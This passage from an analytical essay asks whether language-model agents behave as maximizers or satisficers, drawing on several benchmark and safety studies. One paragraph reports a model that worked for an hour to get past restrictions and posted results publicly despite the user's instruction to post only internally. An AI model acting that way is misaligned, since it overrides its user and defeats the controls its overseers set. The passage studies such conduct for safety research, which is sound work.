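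But the models weren't maximizing their reward, which took the targets and diminishing returns into account. GPT-4o mini kept adding units while its reward got worse. A simpler explanation is that a language model tends to continue patterns, such as 10, 15, 20, 25. Other trials also fit this explanation better than any kind of maximizing. Claude 3.5 Haiku spent part of one trial using only the amounts 0 and 7, and GPT-4o mini harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation even when the stock was full. A newer abstract of *BioBlue* also suggests that the models may increasingly copy their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. It doesn't explain why the runaway failures occur only with several objectives.

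Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by hiding the model's earlier actions and showing it only the current amounts. The overshooting should mostly disappear if the model was copying itself, but continue if the model was defaulting to "more is better".

It is also hard to tell how common the failures are, because the paper prints selected failures and no total scores, and some trials went well to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages would hide the pattern, because each run fails at a different step and may favour either objective. That is a good reason to read individual runs, but a count of failed trials would still have helped. Newer models may also behave differently from these two.

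### Language models as optimizers

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) asked language models to find the best settings for functions and physical design problems by trial and error. Whatever the prompt, the models always made their next proposal close to the best point so far, like the parcel-swapping program that got stuck at 52 km. That worked well when there were many good valleys to descend into, but when the best point was isolated, the models lost to standard search programs that explored more widely.

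In *OPT-BENCH* (2026), models adjusted machine learning programs using feedback from earlier attempts. GPT-4o beat a random baseline by 13 wins to 7 after five steps, and by 18 to 2 after twenty. But o3-mini went from 12 wins to 14, then down to 13. On combinatorial problems, such as route-finding, feedback helped less and less.

These models are improvers, but they were not very good maximizers in these tests. The results are weaker evidence about what the models were pursuing, because a maximizer that searches badly looks the same from outside as a system that only tries to do a little better each time. Poor search may not be a lasting limitation, since AI agents have solved much harder problems in 2026, often with long searches and many attempts.

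### Stopping and persisting

A model that stops acting may have reached its target, or it may have lost track of the task. In *MerchantBench* (2026), language models ran a simulated online shop with the aim of finishing with as much money as possible. No amount counted as enough, yet some agents gradually stopped intervening and failed to follow up on their earlier decisions. Human operators stayed active and did substantially better. The paper interprets the agents' inactivity as a loss of coherence over a long task, although the inactivity alone could suggest that they had decided they had enough money.

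*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) gave agents no task. In 18 runs, no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. An agent with an open-ended goal of its own might have used the free time to pursue it. But 18 runs is a small sample, and an agent that pursues only the goals people give it would also do neither when it has no goal.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks often kept trying when it met an obstacle in its working environment, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the public instructions for the task called for posting them on a public site. Earlier models gave up on the public posting. The new one worked for an hour to get past the restrictions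 blocking it, then posted the results publicly. OpenAI paused access and later restored it with closer monitoring and further training. Part of the problem was that the models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training them to remember helped.

This persistence is alarming, but either a maximizer or a satisficer could show it. A satisficer has a reason to keep looking for a way until it meets its target, and posting a result is a target that an agent can fully meet. To tell the two apart, you would have to know what the model did after posting.

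The software around a model also affects when it stops. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes *explicit agency*, where a program keeps prompting the model to act until the task is done, from *implicit agency*, where the drive comes from training. A model that would normally stop after one answer can work for hours inside such a loop, so a comparison of two models' persistence should use the same loop for both.

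### Are present models satisficers?

In an online discussion in February 2026, one participant argued that current models are satisficers. Old thought experiments predicted that a machine would keep fetching water because it could never be quite certain that the tank was full. Current models seem instead to finish the task and stop without pursuing the last fraction of a percent, even when the instruction is as vague as "be helpful".

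A critic replied that AI models stop mainly because their capabilities are limited. Their work deteriorates as the record of a task gets longer, and they don't learn well from what happens during the task. The critic predicted that a more capable future model with the same values would maximize. Others thought the question would soon be out of date, because people will want AI systems that they can tell to keep making things better without a stopping point.

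*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a different reason to expect change, which is that training AI to solve hard problems selects for tenacity. It concedes that a simple drug might cure Alzheimer's disease, but argues that a cure for ageing would take a system that plans, runs its own experiments and persists through obstacles. Companies will train for such results, it argues, and will get driven systems along with them. The drive can be useful even if its target isn't quite right. Prehistoric people who doggedly pursued hot meals and sharper axes left more descendants, even though that wasn't their goal.

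The example also suggests a limit to the argument, because someone who will walk all day for a hot meal still stops eating when they are full. Tenacity means not giving up before you reach a goal, which is compatible with stopping there. To conclude that tenacious systems never have enough, you would also have to assume that training favours goals without a limit. That may well be true when the reward keeps growing with the result, as with profit, but it is much less obvious when the reward is for passing a fixed set of tests.

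The three positions make different predictions:

| Position | With better memory and more computing time | After training on long, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Present models satisfice | They finish more tasks, but do no more work after finishing | They keep going longer when the target is unmet, and still stop when they meet it |
| Limited capability makes them stop | They do more and more work after the target is met | Any change comes from the added capability |
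| Hard tasks select for tenacity | Little change without new training | They persist more than equally capable models trained on short tasks, perhaps on easy jobs too |

The shop agents fit the second position, since they stopped without reaching any target. OpenAI's long-running model fits both the first and the third. It was more capable than earlier models as well as differently trained, so its behavior can't be used to decide between the second and third. Models can be described as satisficers on short tasks, where they usually stop. Even there, satisficing is hard to distinguish from a habit of stopping where training examples stopped, and such a habit gives less assurance about unfamiliar tasks than a threshold for a good enough result would.

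A more decisive experiment would give capable models an easy job with a clear finish, the same loop and a much larger budget than the job needs, then record how they use the remainder. It would compare models trained on long tasks with equally capable models trained on short ones. Repeating the job with higher stakes would help distinguish a maximizer that stops because further checks are not worth the resources from a satisficer that stops because its result is good enough.
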